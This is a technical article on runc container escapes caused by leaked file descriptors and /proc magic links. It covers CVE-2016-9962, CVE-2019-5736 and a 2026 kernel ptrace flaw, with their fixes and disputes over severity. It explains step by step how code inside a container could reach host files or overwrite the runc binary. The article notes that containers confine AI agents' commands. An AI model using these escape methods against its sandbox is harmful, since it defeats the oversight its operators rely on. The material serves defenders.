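# Leaked file descriptors in container runtimes and the escapes they allow

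## How a container is started and entered

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel gives them their own file tree, their own list of processes and usually their own network. Developers use containers to ship a program with the files it needs. Many operators also use them to confine untrusted code, including the commands that AI agents run. A container runtime is the program that sets up a container's processes. The most common one is runc, which Docker, containerd and most Kubernetes installations use to create containers and start more processes inside them.

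runc starts out on the host, normally as root, and it has to open host files to do its work. A leaked file descriptor is one of those files or directories, still open and within reach of code in the container. Three flaws in runc turned on such leaks: CVE-2016-9962, CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626, to give them their numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each of them allowed a container escape, meaning access from inside a container to host files or host execution that the container should have denied.

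### One kernel, several views

Unlike a virtual machine, which runs its own kernel, a container shares the host's. When a process in a container opens a file or sends data over the network, it makes a system call to the same kernel that serves every other process on the host. Any separation comes from restrictions the kernel applies to the process in the container.

Most of the separation comes from namespaces, which each give a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. Processes in a mount namespace have their own set of mounted file systems. Processes in a PID namespace have their own process numbers, and the container's first process is number 1. Processes in the container cannot see the host's processes, but the host can see all of theirs. Other namespaces cover the network, the host name, and user and group IDs.

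Docker adds further limits by default. According to Dragon Sector, the security-competition team whose members Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found the 2019 flaw, these include a much reduced set of capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority), a seccomp filter that blocks some system calls, and control groups that limit memory and processor time. The first process in a Docker container still runs as root. Unless the container has a user namespace, which can map that root to an ordinary user on the host, the kernel treats the process as the owner of any of root's files it can reach. Normally it cannot reach the host's files because no path in its file tree leads to them, but it doesn't need a path to use a file that is already open.

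### File descriptors

According to the Linux manual page *open(2)*, a successful call to open a file returns a file descriptor, a small nonnegative integer that indexes a table the kernel keeps for each process. Descriptors 0, 1 and 2 are by convention standard input, standard output and standard error, and a newly opened file gets the lowest free number. Each descriptor refers to an entry in a system-wide table of open files. The entry records the current position in the file and the mode in which the process opened it.

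The kernel checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file. Later reads and writes go through the descriptor, and the kernel does not check the path or its permissions again. If someone deletes the path or puts another file in its place, the descriptor still refers to the original file. According to the Linux man-pages, a program can create a file with read-only permissions and get a writable descriptor from the same call, because the permissions apply only to later opens.

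A process can therefore use a descriptor for a file that it could not have opened itself. In an example from the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)*, a user's shell creates a pipe and starts a program under the unprivileged account "nobody" to read from it. The program can read the text from descriptor 0, but when it tries to open the pipe itself, the kernel refuses because the pipe belongs to the shell's user.

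When a process forks, the child receives a copy of the parent's file descriptor table. When a process starts a new program with the system call execve, the kernel replaces the program in memory but keeps the process and, by default, its open descriptors. Shells depend on this to redirect output. A process can also send a descriptor to another process over a local socket.

A process can mark a descriptor close-on-exec to keep it from passing into the next program. The kernel then closes the descriptor during execve, though a forked child still inherits it. In a program with several threads, one thread may open a file, and another may fork and start a new program before the first marks the descriptor. The new program then inherits the descriptor by accident. Linux therefore lets a program request the mark in the same call that opens the file.

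Linux programs can also open a file with the O_PATH flag to get a more limited descriptor. It refers to a location in the file system without opening the file itself, and reads and writes through it fail. This restriction protects less when the location is a directory, because a process can still make the directory its working directory or open other files relative to it.

### Magic links in /proc

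The kernel exposes the state of each process under /proc, and /proc/self links to the directory for the process that accesses it. In that directory, /proc/self/fd contains one link for each open file descriptor, /proc/self/exe links to the running program's executable file, and /proc/self/cwd links to the working directory.

These entries in /proc look like symbolic links, but they are what the Linux man page *symlink(7)* calls magic links. An ordinary symbolic link contains a path, which the kernel looks up in the file tree of the process that follows the link. In a container, a link to /etc/passwd therefore leads to the container's own /etc/passwd, whoever made the link. With a magic link, the kernel goes straight to the open object without looking up a path. According to the man page, magic links can bypass the ordinary restrictions of mount namespaces, and attackers have used them for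 this.

If a process in a container has a descriptor for a host directory, the descriptor's link in `/proc/self/fd` leads to that directory, and a longer path through the link continues in the host's tree. Changing the root directory doesn't prevent this. The kernel keeps a process from climbing above its root by stopping `..` when a lookup reaches the root, but a lookup that starts elsewhere on the host never reaches it.

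Following a magic link opens the object again, so the kernel still checks permissions on the file itself, as the pipe example showed. If the container's root user is also root on the host, these checks rarely block access.

The link to the program file works in the same way. Opening it opens the program's file, and a user can also run another copy of the program from it, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_exe(5)*. Another link, /proc/pid/root (where pid is a process's number), leads to that process's root directory. According to the man page *proc_pid_root(5)*, it provides the file system as that process sees it, including its mounts and namespaces. So if a process inside a container is allowed to follow another process's links, it can see the files that the other process sees.

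### The dumpable flag

Whether it may follow them depends partly on a flag called "dumpable", which originally determined whether the kernel writes a process's memory to disk after a crash. Because a memory image can contain secrets, the kernel came to use the same flag to decide who may inspect a live process. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)*, turning the flag off prevents debuggers from attaching to the process and changes the ownership of its files in /proc.

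Michael Kerrisk, a long-time maintainer of the Linux manual pages, described the order in which the kernel checks whether one process may access another. The kernel first refuses access unless the two processes' user and group IDs match or the caller has the capability CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which allows a process to trace others. It then refuses access if the target is not dumpable and the caller lacks that capability. Without a user namespace, root in the container and a runc process that has just arrived from the host both have user ID 0, so the ID comparison would not stop the container's root from accessing runc, but marking runc as not dumpable can.

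A process's dumpable flag is normally on (set to 1). Under default settings, the kernel turns it off when the process changes its effective user or group, and a process can also turn off its own flag. Kerrisk (2020) added to the manual that execve turns the flag back on, except for some programs that carry special privileges. A runtime that relies on the flag to hide its open files must therefore close them by the time it starts the container's program.

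### runc run, step by step

The command `runc run` creates a container and starts its first program. The steps below follow the order in the source code of recent runc releases (runc's *Changelog* dates version 1.4.1 to 12 March 2026). Several of the precautions in these steps exist because of the three flaws.

On the host, runc reads the container's configuration, which includes the path of the directory that will become the container's file tree. It then runs its own program file again with the argument "init". This second process, runc init, will move into the container and eventually become the container's program. In current releases, runc first makes a protected copy of its program file and runs the copy instead.

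runc init cannot do its work without some open files. runc hands it standard input, output and error, any files the caller has asked to pass to the container, a socket for the configuration, a socket for synchronising with the parent, a pipe for log messages, the copy of the program file, and a descriptor for the "exec fifo", a named pipe that later serves as a starting signal. If the container has a terminal, there is a socket for that too. Just before launching runc init, runc marks every descriptor from 3 upwards as close-on-exec. The files on the list get through because the Go language's library, which launches the process, makes duplicates of them that lack the mark.

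runc init then sets up the namespaces, using C code that runs before the rest of runc init. This code reads from the configuration socket which namespaces to join and which to create. A new container mostly gets new namespaces, though containers in a Kubernetes pod, for instance, share a network namespace. Before joining existing namespaces, runc init turns off its dumpable flag. A process cannot change its own PID namespace, only that of its future children, so runc init has to fork again afterwards, and the child goes on to become the container's program.

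The child is now in a new mount namespace, but it can still see the host's whole file tree because the namespace begins as a copy of the old one. runc opens the container's file tree as a directory, mounts the container's file systems inside it, and creates its devices. If runc init cannot reach the source of a mount itself, the runc process on the host opens the source and sends the descriptor across the socket. To change the root, runc init opens the host's root directory, moves into the container's tree, and has the kernel swap the two. Its working directory is then briefly the old root, which belongs to the host. It detaches the old root from the namespace, moves to the new one, and closes both directories.

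Once the host's file tree is no longer visible, runc sets the host name, applies the container's AppArmor profile (a further set of access rules, where the host uses them), makes some paths read-only and hides others. It reports to its parent process that it is ready and waits for a reply before giving up its privileges.

runc init gives up its privileges in a fixed order. It marks all descriptors not meant for the container as close-on-exec, sets the working directory, reduces the capabilities that the process can ever hold, switches to the container's user, and then applies the final set of capabilities. It sets the working directory while still root because root may be able to enter a directory that the container's user cannot. If the kernel refuses, runc init tries again after switching user, since that user may be able to enter a directory that root cannot. Before applying the final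 capabilities, it checks that the working directory is inside the container and stops if it is not.

In the last step, runc finds the program in the container's tree, closes the synchronisation socket and the log pipe, and waits at the exec fifo until the runc process on the host opens the other end. It then closes the fifo, closes every other descriptor that the container should not have, and calls execve. Those other descriptors already carry the close-on-exec mark, but the kernel acts on the mark only during execve, after it has looked up the program to run. runc closes them earlier because, as a comment in the source warns, the program's path could itself lead through one of runc's own descriptors.

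The table shows one process at each of these steps, assuming the container has no terminal and the caller passes no extra files. The descriptor numbers depend on the order in which runc passes the files. They change if, for example, runc is already running from a protected copy and doesn't need to make another.

| Descriptor | runc init starts | Root directory changes | Waiting at the exec fifo | Container's program runs | Should it survive? |
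|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2: standard input, output, error | open | open | open | open | yes |
| 3: configuration socket | open | open | open, close-on-exec | closed | no |
| 4: synchronisation socket | open | open | closed | closed | no |
| 5: log pipe | open | open | closed | closed | no |
| 6: copy of runc's program file | open | open | open, close-on-exec | closed | no |
| 7: exec fifo (location only) | open | open | open, close-on-exec | closed | no |
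| next free number: container's file tree, opened from the host | not yet open | open | closed | closed | no |
| next free number: host's root directory | not yet open | open | closed | closed | no |

Leaking some of the descriptors in the table would do much more harm than leaking others. A process cannot reopen a socket through /proc. For that reason, Dragon Sector saw little use in runc's descriptors when it examined them in 2019, before finding another way into the host. A leaked descriptor for the host's root directory would do the most harm, because every file on the host lies below it.

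### runc exec and the exposed interval

The command runc exec starts another process in a running container. Docker's docker exec relies on it, as does any system that keeps one container open and sends commands into it. On the host, runc launches runc init almost as it does when starting a container, with the same sockets, log pipe and copy of its program file. It leaves out the exec fifo because there is no separate starting signal to wait for. In the example above, descriptors 0 to 6 would be present and 7 would not.

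To enter a running container, runc init joins the container's namespaces instead of creating new ones. The mount namespace it joins already has a complete file tree, so runc doesn't need to make any mounts or switch the root directory. runc init still drops its privileges, sets and checks the working directory, closes the leftover descriptors and calls execve.

The larger difference is whether other processes are already running in the container. During `runc run`, the new container is usually empty, so no hostile process can watch `runc init` unless the container shares a PID namespace with others. During `runc exec`, the code that the container is supposed to confine is already running, and it can see `runc init` in `/proc` as soon as `runc init` forks into the container's PID namespace. Until `runc init` calls `execve`, its `/proc/<pid>/exe` link points to the runc binary, and its file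 descriptor table holds the descriptors that runc gave it on the host.

That interval is short, and runc limits what can happen during it. Dragon Sector looked for a moment when a joining process was visible in the container but still had the host's file system because it had not yet joined the container's mount namespace. They found none, because runc joins all the namespaces before it forks. They also considered the links to the process's working directory and root directory, which could point to the host before the process had fully entered the container, but they could not use them because runc was not dumpable.

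However, the flag only controls whether other processes can inspect runc init, not what runc init itself does. At the end of the interval, runc init enters a working directory and looks up a program, both in a file tree that the container's own code may have rearranged. The kernel resolves both paths for a process that came from the host and may still have host files open.

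## Joining a running container without exposing host files

CVE-2016-9962 let code in a running container inspect a process that an operator was adding with runc exec, before runc had confined that process. At that point, the new process still had one of runc's directories on the host open. Aleksa Sarai of SUSE and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker discovered the flaw, and McCauley (2017) announced it in *Docker 1.12.6* on 10 January 2017, along with the Docker release that fixed it. According to that advisory, a container's main process, if it ran as root, could trace the new process and gain access to its descriptors. It could then escape, or alter runc's state before the new process was fully inside the container. Other software built on runc was also affected. The vulnerability database Vulners lists every runc version before 1.0.0-rc3 as affected.

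### A directory that runc exec did not need

The open directory was the container's state directory, where runc keeps its records of the container on the host. In 2016, runc opened this directory every time it launched runc init, passed the descriptor to that process, and put the descriptor's number in an environment variable. runc init needed the directory only when creating a container, so the code for joining one did not use the descriptor and left it open until the kernel closed it at execve.

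The directory itself contains little of interest, but a process in the container that gains access to it can move up through its parent directories to the host's root directory.

One of the two ways code in the container could reach the descriptor was through ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to stop another process and read or change its memory. Sarai's patch *libcontainer* (2016) describes how a process in the container could trace runc init and stop it from closing the directory. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9962* warns that tracing could also allow a complete escape through the new process's memory or system calls.

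The other way was to follow the descriptor's link in `/proc/<pid>/fd` while runc init still had the directory open. This required good timing but no tracing. In 2016 runc init left its dumpable flag on, so in a container without a user namespace, neither the ID comparison nor the dumpable check blocked this.

### Two changes in runc

Crosby (2016), in *Set init processes as non-dumpable*, fixed runc with a patch that added 16 lines. The patch makes runc init turn off its dumpable flag before it joins any namespace, and stop with an error if the kernel refuses. From the moment other processes in the container can see runc init, they cannot trace it or follow its links unless they have the tracing capability. The programs people run in containers are unaffected because execve turns the flag back on.

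Second, runc init explicitly closes the state directory immediately before it calls execve. The directory was already marked close-on-exec, but the kernel of the time handled the mark too late to protect it.

Sarai had proposed a different fix on 29 November 2016, eight days before Crosby's patch. It would make runc open the state directory only when creating a container, so that runc exec had nothing to leak. The patch changed about 80 lines in five files, and the developers agreed that it was too complicated for a security fix. They planned to merge it after the flaw became public. SUSE added Sarai's patch to its own package, on top of Crosby's, without waiting for the merge.

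Sarai's version was the more thorough of the two. Crosby's patch alone leaves the directory open inside the container for a while, protected only if the kernel checks the dumpable flag correctly. In the description of Sarai's patch, Sarai called directory descriptors "quite dangerous in the context of mount namespaces" and argued that runc should stop passing them around altogether. Current releases have largely stopped doing so, and runc itself no longer hands runc init a directory at launch.

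### Why close-on-exec was not enough

Suppose runc init calls execve with its dumpable flag off and the host directory still open but marked close-on-exec. In 2016, the kernel turned the flag back on for the new program before closing the marked descriptors, so the process could briefly be inspected while it still had the directory open.

A root process in the container that followed the link during that moment would pass the kernel's check and get its own descriptor, which would still work after the kernel closed the original an instant later. The table shows the sequence before and after the kernel developers changed it.

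| Moment | Old order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| runc init calls execve | flag off, directory open: kernel refuses access | flag off, directory open: kernel refuses access |
| kernel makes the first change | flag on, directory open: **kernel allows access** | flag off, directory closed: nothing to reach |
| kernel makes the second change | flag on, directory closed: nothing to reach | flag on, directory closed: nothing to reach |
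| new program runs | flag on, directory closed | flag on, directory closed |

Crosby reported the problem, and Sarai's kernel patch *fs* (2016) fixed it by moving the function call that closes marked descriptors earlier in execve. Eric Biederman, a kernel developer who works on namespaces, replied that he had expected an existing lock to prevent this race. He looked again and found that only the code for attaching a tracer takes that lock, not the code for reading a link in `/proc`.

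Kernel developers adopted the change as commit 613cc2b6. In the commit message, Sarai marked it for inclusion in stable kernels from version 3.2 onwards and named container runtimes as the programs most at risk. runc still had to close the directory itself, since it runs on whatever kernel the host has. Closing it before execve is safe with either order, because the flag is still off then.

### The dispute over severity

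Red Hat at first thought the flaw hardly mattered on its systems. Trevor Jay of its product security team called it "extremely difficult to exploit" on 3 January 2017, a week before Docker's announcement, in the company's bug record, Prpič's *CVE-2016-9962 docker* (2017). Jay had checked two Docker builds, which both withheld the tracing capability, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, from containers by default. The older build also blocked the ptrace system call. Jay concluded that only containers with elevated privileges were at risk. In a reply to Docker's advisory on 11 January, Jay rated the flaw moderate and wrote that operators could prevent such attacks completely, kernel bugs aside, by never granting the capability or running privileged containers.

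That argument applies to a process that has to trace runc init, but not to one that follows a link in `/proc`, because following a link is an ordinary file operation that a ptrace filter doesn't block. The dumpable check also doesn't require the capability when the dumpable flag is on, and before the fix the flag was on for all of runc init's life. Two weeks before Jay's first comment, Sarai had pointed out in the kernel patch, posted to a public mailing list, that an attacker could use the race in execve without the capability.

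Sagie Dulce, a researcher at the container security company Aqua Security, made the same point about the runc flaw in January 2017. According to SecurityWeek's *Docker Patches Container Escape Vulnerability*, Dulce considered the attack much easier with the capability but possible without it, given the right timing. Red Hat adopted this view in June 2020, when Jason Shepherd raised the rating to Important because an attacker did not need the capability, contrary to what was "previously thought". The correction did not affect Jay's separate argument that SELinux would block access to host files even through a leaked descriptor.

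The numerical scores differ too. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the flaw 6.4 out of 10, and Red Hat gives it 7.5. They disagree on only one component of the score, "scope", which records whether an attacker can affect things beyond the vulnerable component's own authority. Red Hat says an attacker can, while the NVD says otherwise. Red Hat's answer seems better, because the flaw gives access from a container to its host. Linux distributors also disagree. SUSE rates the flaw moderate, and Arch Linux rates it high in its *CVE-2016-9962 log*.

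Anyone who runs untrusted code in containers has reason to be cautious about two ratings on which the scores agree. Both assessors rate the privileges an attacker needs as "high", but here that means root inside the container, which Docker grants by default. They also rate the attack's complexity as high, which makes sense for a single attempt at a short race, but every further runc exec gives the attacker another try.

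### The cost for containers started without root

Crosby's fix broke rootless containers, which ordinary users start without root on the host. These containers depend on a user namespace. To set one up, the runtime has to write the mapping between user IDs inside and outside the container to runc init's files under `/proc`. When runc init turns off its dumpable flag, the kernel makes the host's root the owner of those files, and an ordinary user's runtime can no longer write to them.

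Eight days after Docker's announcement, Sarai (2017) proposed in *procfs* that the kernel leave the ownership of such writable files unchanged. Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, objected that this would affect far more files than the ones runc needed. Biederman thought the patch was wrong because the dumpable flag also marks processes that have changed user and may still hold secrets from before the change, which the new user's other processes should not be able to access.

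Biederman advised leaving the flag on when creating a new user namespace, since no hostile process could be waiting in it, and turning it off afterwards. He also believed that a recent kernel commit, bfedb589252c, had removed the need for the flag. Root in a container's user namespace could previously use its tracing capability on a process as soon as the process joined the namespace, but after the commit the capability had no effect until the process called execve. Sarai answered that this would not help containers without their own user namespace, where an attacker doesn't need the capability.

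Sarai tried the suggested order anyway. It worked for the ID mapping, but runc then failed to write the file that sets which processes the kernel kills first when memory runs out. Sarai gave up and left the flag on for all rootless containers, commenting that security was "simply not a major concern" for them.

That is fair for the host's root, because a rootless runtime can leak only files its user could open. But on a developer's own machine, those files may include source code and login keys. runc later narrowed the exception. Current releases leave the flag on if runc init has no existing namespaces to join and turn it off otherwise, so entering a running rootless container is protected again.

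### Processes that are exiting

In May 2026, a hole came to light in the dumpable check, introduced by the commit that Biederman had recommended. The security company Qualys found it and described it in *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function (CVE-2026-46333)* (2026). The kernel kept the dumpable flag in its record of a process's memory. When a process exits, the kernel releases that record first and closes the files slightly later. In between, there was no flag to check, and the kernel skipped the check instead of refusing access. Another process with the same user and group IDs could then copy the exiting process's open descriptors, even if that process had turned its flag off.

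The flaw had been in the kernel since November 2016. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46333 kernel* (2026) notes that Jann Horn, a security researcher, warned of this kind of theft in October 2020. He also proposed a fix, but the kernel developers never merged it. Qualys, which had working exploits, reported the flaw on 11 May 2026. Three days later, Linus Torvalds published a patch that saves a copy of the flag when a process gives up its memory.

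Torvalds's quick fix kept the flag but not the user namespace that went with it, so the kernel applied the host's rules to some exited processes. Horn and Brauner warned that tools running containers inside other containers could lose legitimate access to information about those processes. In *kernel task_exec_state*, Brauner (2026) then submitted a more thorough change for Linux 7.2, which keeps both the flag and the namespace with a process until the kernel has finished with it.

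The flaw matters for runtimes because runc has relied on this check since Crosby's repair. If runc init dies while joining a container, it is an exiting process with its flag off. In a container without a user namespace, it may also have the same IDs as the container's root. On an unpatched kernel, its descriptors could then be briefly exposed despite the repair. To address this risk, the developers of OpenVZ's *ve/ptrace* patch extended their container system's own restrictions to exiting processes.

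There is less reason to think the flaw gives a practical escape through runc. Qualys's four exploits all attack programs found on ordinary Linux installations, not container runtimes. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity for OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes platform, because an attacker needs local access, which the default settings restrict. That reasoning applies less to a Docker host that lets an agent run commands as root in its containers. Updating runc does not fix the flaw, so operators of such hosts also need a patched kernel.

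The likely harm is also smaller than it was in 2016, because runc exec no longer passes the state directory to runc init. On this point, Sarai's original proposal has proved more reliable than the flag, since a mistake in the kernel's checks cannot expose a directory that runc never opened.

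## Keeping the runtime's program file from being overwritten

The 2016 fixes protect runc init until it calls execve, which is enough only if the process then runs one of the container's own programs and has nothing left from the host that needs protecting. In CVE-2019-5736, code in a container could get runc init to start runc a second time, then use that second run to overwrite runc's program file on the host. The next person to start or enter a container on that machine ran the attacker's file as root.

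Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found the flaw through a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams solve security puzzles. One task at the 35C3 hacker congress involved sandboxes that outside processes can join. According to Dragon Sector, the two noticed on the way home that docker exec works the same way. They had a working attack on 1 January 2019 and reported it to Docker that day. Docker forwarded the report to runc's maintainers on 2 January, and the developers discussed possible fixes from 3 to 5 January. Sarai (2019) announced the flaw and a patch on 11 February in *CVE-2019-5736*, which listed all versions of runc as vulnerable.

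Sarai gave exploit code to several vendors that had asked for it to test their patches, and planned to publish it on 18 February. Dragon Sector published its own detailed description on 13 February, so operators had less than a week to patch.

The attack required someone on the host to either create a container from the attacker's image or run docker exec in a container where the attacker had already been able to write files. Any command worked, as long as it ran as root in the container.

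### How runc came to run itself

Code that controlled the container's file tree could make the name of an ordinary program lead to `/proc/self/exe`, the magic link to whatever program the current process is running. When runc init looked up that name to start the program, the process was already confined to the container but still running runc. The link therefore led to the runc file on the host, and the kernel started runc again.

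When execve started the second run, it turned the dumpable flag back on. This undid the protection from 2016 and let other processes in the container follow the process's links. The container's code could also run inside the process itself, because the second runc loaded its shared libraries (files of common code) at startup from the only file tree it could access, the container's.

Linux does not allow a file to be opened for writing while a process is executing it, and returns the error ETXTBSY ("text file busy"). It does allow reading, so a process in the container could open runc's file for reading, keep the descriptor, and wait for the second runc to exit. Once nothing was executing the file, the process could reopen it for writing through the descriptor's link in `/proc`. The container's root passed the permission check because, without a user namespace, it was also the host's root.

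| Moment | Dumpable flag of runc's process | What container code can do with the host's runc file |
|---|---|---|
| runc init enters the container | off | nothing |
| runc init starts runc again | on | open it, but not for writing |
| the second runc ends | process gone | reopen it for writing and replace its contents |
| someone next uses runc on the host | not relevant | its replacement runs as root |

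A program that replaces runc's binary starts with more privileges than any process inside a container has. runc sets up the namespaces and drops privileges itself, so it starts with every capability and with the whole host visible to it.

Iwaniuk and Popławski had first tried something similar with the links in `/proc/<pid>/map_files`, which lead to the files a process has mapped into memory. This failed because the kernel lets a process follow those links, even its own, only if it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The kernel did not require this capability for `/proc/self/exe`.

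Sarai scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10, assuming no loss of confidentiality. That assumption is hard to justify, because an attacker who gains root on the host can read any file there. Rating the confidentiality impact as high would raise the score to 7.5.

### A leak without an inherited descriptor

runc did not leave a descriptor open in this case. The host file was within reach because the kernel keeps its own reference to the program file of every running process, and `/proc/self/exe` makes that reference available. For code in the container, the link did the same work as a leaked descriptor: it led to an object on the host without any path to look up.

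The difference matters for the repair. The kernel's reference is not in the process's descriptor table, so a close-on-exec mark cannot apply to it, and closing every descriptor before execve leaves it in place. A runtime can't give the reference up either, since a process has to be running some program. It can only choose which file the reference leads to. (A user namespace, a suitable SELinux policy or a read-only file system for runc would also have stopped the write, though none of them removes the reference.)

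### Two repairs that the developers rejected

The first proposal was for runc to refuse to start itself. It would open the program it was about to run, compare that file with its own program file, and stop if they were the same. If they differed, runc would start the program through the descriptor it had already opened, so that nobody could swap the file after the check.

Dragon Sector explains that this check fails because the file runc starts is not always the file the kernel runs. A script names an interpreter in its first line, and a program file can name a loader. In both cases the kernel runs the named program. If a script in the container named the link to runc as its interpreter, runc would compare the script with its own file, find that they differ, and go ahead. Three days after the announcement, Sarai gave the same answer to a developer who had suggested forbidding `/proc/self/exe`,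 saying that a program cannot safely verify from outside the kernel that it is not about to run its own file.

That exchange took place on 14 February in a discussion that Random-Liu (2019) started with *Runc uses more memory during start up after the fix*.

The second proposal was to launch the container's processes from a static program, which contains all the library code it needs. Such a program loads nothing from the container's tree, so the container's code couldn't get into the second run. But with the dumpable flag back on, another process in the container could still open the program file through the link in `/proc`. It had to do so before the second runc exited, which happens soon because runc has received no arguments and has nothing to do. Dragon Sector found that this was enough time to build an exploit that worked every time. The static program would still have stopped malicious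 images, presumably because a new container has no other process to open the link.

### Running runc from a sealed copy

The developers' fix still lets a container make runc run itself, but changes which file the container reaches that way. *nsenter* (Sarai and Brauner, 2019), the patch, adds 232 lines, nearly all in a new C file. runc init runs this code before it reads which namespaces to join.

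runc init first checks whether it is already running from a protected copy. It opens its own program file and asks the kernel for the file's seals, which are permanent restrictions that a process can place on a file in memory. If it finds exactly the four seals that runc uses, it carries on into the container.

Otherwise, runc init creates a memfd, a file that exists only in memory and has no path, and copies the runc program into it. It then applies the four seals, which forbid writing to the file, making it longer, making it shorter, and changing the seals. Next, it runs the copy with the same arguments and environment. The copy makes the same check, finds the seals, and goes on to join the namespaces. If runc init cannot make or run the copy, it stops with an error instead of continuing from the file on disk.

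From then on, `/proc/self/exe` leads to the copy. Container code can still open the copy and wait for runc to exit, but the seals block writes even after that. Even a successful write would change only a temporary file in memory, and the next runc command would still start from the file on disk.

The version that Sarai attached to the announcement recognised the copy less strictly, by its name and the type of file system it was on. According to a comment in that version, a memfd is hard to tell from an ordinary file in memory. Checking the seals removes the ambiguity because it tests the property that runc relies on.

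Florian Weimer of Red Hat objected the day after the announcement. He found it odd for a security update to depend on a new system call, and asked whether runc really needed the seals. He had not expected the kernel to allow a memfd to run as a program, which looked to him like a kernel bug that nobody could now fix without breaking runc. He suggested making a copy that belonged to a different user and not caring what happened to it.

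Sarai replied that seals let runc verify that it is running from a safe copy, even on a host set up in an unexpected way. Sarai answered the supposed bug by pointing out that the kernel only refuses to run a file that someone has open for writing, and nobody can open a sealed file for writing. A copy under another owner would not work for rootless containers, because an ordinary user cannot transfer a file to another owner. Sarai also doubted that it would help elsewhere, since root in the container may be able to ignore file ownership.

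The point about verification seems to me the strongest of these, 

because changing the owner protects runc only if nobody has configured the host in a way that defeats it. Weimer had a point about the system call, which Linux has had only since version 3.17. The version that Sarai merged into runc falls back on an unnamed temporary file where the call is missing. Weimer doubted this fallback too, since a process can give such a file a name again. Sarai answered that an attacker would need a process on the host to do that, but agreed that the fallback was weaker, because runc cannot tell an unnamed temporary file from an ordinary deleted one.

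### The memory cost of the copy

Problems with the copy appeared within two days. Random-Liu reported on 13 February that a test container with a 10 MB memory limit, which had never failed before, now often ran out of memory at startup. runc applies a container's limits to itself before starting the container's program, because Sarai saw no other safe way to constrain that program. The copy therefore counted against the container's memory limit.

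Random-Liu measured the smallest memory limit at which Docker could still run a trivial command. After the security update, that minimum rose from 6 MB to 16 MB with a dynamically linked runc of 11 MB, and from 4 MB to 10 MB with a static runc of about 8 MB. Few real workloads fit in so little memory, but the update broke those that did.

Random-Liu asked for a switch to turn the copying off on hosts that keep runc on a read-only file system. Sarai refused to make the protection easy to disable, because an administrator might make the file system writable while runc was running. Another developer, cgwalters, suggested keeping one runc process running permanently, so that the kernel would always refuse writes to its file. Sarai worried about what would happen when that process restarted, and didn't want to give a container any reference to a host program. His caution looks justified, since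 kernel developers temporarily removed the block on writing to running programs in 2024.

runc went on to use a lighter method, which presented its program file to the container through a temporary read-only mount instead of copying it. According to the changelog of runc, this caused performance problems, and the developers removed it in 1.2.0-rc.1 (April 2024) and 1.1.15 (October 2024). runc then made a full copy in all cases again, and the developers looked for other ways to save memory.

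| Protection | Releases | Extra memory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy | since February 2019 | about 10 MB for each process started | still in use where the overlay is unavailable |
| Read-only mount | until 1.1.15 and 1.2.0-rc.1 | no copy | removed for poor performance |
| runc-dmz | 1.2.0 only, optional | copy of about 8 KB | removed in 1.2.1 |
| memfd-bind | 1.2.0 until 1.5.0-rc.1, optional | about 10 MB in total | removed as never particularly useful |
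| Overlay mount | since 1.2.0 | effectively none | used where the kernel and privileges allow |

runc-dmz was a tiny program that ran between runc init and the container's program, so that runc had to protect only the tiny one. It caused trouble with capabilities and SELinux, and lasted ten days after the release of 1.2.0. The other option, memfd-bind, was a background process that kept a single sealed copy and mounted it over runc's file. Its documentation, runc's *memfd-bind*, warns that if someone kills the process, nobody can run runc until an administrator clears the mount.

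runc 1.2.0, released on 22 October 2024, introduced the lasting solution, a private overlay mount that shows runc's program file through a separate layer and keeps the container from changing the original. Sarai had named this approach in the 2019 patch as something to add later, and described in the discussion with Random-Liu how all containers could then share one cached copy of the program. At the time Sarai thought the approach too complicated, partly because runc would have to set up the mount before touching the container's namespaces.

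The overlay needs Linux 5.1 or later and enough privileges. Rootless containers usually still get a full copy, unless runc itself runs inside a user namespace on Linux 5.11 or later. The copy exists for a few hundred milliseconds with runc run and runc exec. It no longer counts against the container's memory limit, except in one deprecated configuration.

According to runc's documentation, a shared copy is slightly less secure than separate copies against kernel flaws like Dirty COW, which let processes write to files they should only be able to read. The overlay shares cached pages with the real runc file, so it seems to have the same weakness. Operators worried about such flaws have more reason to update the kernel than to go back to copying.

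The seals have changed little. At some point runc added a fifth seal, against future writes, but dropped it in versions 1.3.0-rc.1 and 1.2.6 in March 2025 because it had bugs on older kernels and had never been necessary. According to the version 1.5 code documentation, runc's *package exeseal*, a sealed memfd is still the only copy that runc can fully verify. Sarai drew the same distinction in the reply to Weimer.

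### LXC, Apache Mesos and systemd-nspawn

runc was not the only runtime that brought its own program file into the container. Sarai found the same underlying flaw in LXC, another container runtime, and expected most others to have it as well.

LXC was harder to attack because its programs run for longer. Its counterpart to runc exec, lxc-attach, does not exit until the command in the container finishes, and until then the kernel blocks writes to lxc-attach's program file. Brauner's *Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container* (2019) explains that an attacker would have to leave behind a process that kept trying to write to the file. A malicious image could not succeed at all, because LXC keeps a monitor process running for as long as the container exists, and the attacker's processes die before the monitor exits. LXD, a service that manages LXC containers, was open to attack only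 if someone restarted it for a reason other than an upgrade.

LXC's developers fixed the flaw with the same kind of sealed copy but did not request a CVE number. Brauner (2019), in *CVE-2019-5736 (runC): rexec callers as memfd*, cites the project's policy of not treating escapes from privileged containers as vulnerabilities, because such containers are unsafe anyway. Brauner calls a container "privileged" if its root user is also root on the host. This includes Docker's default containers, even without Docker's `--privileged` option, which gives a container still more power.

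The policy is consistent, and the flaw supports Brauner's warning against running untrusted code in such containers. But runc's maintainers served users better by treating the flaw as a vulnerability, because many people run Docker with its defaults and need to know when an escape becomes possible.

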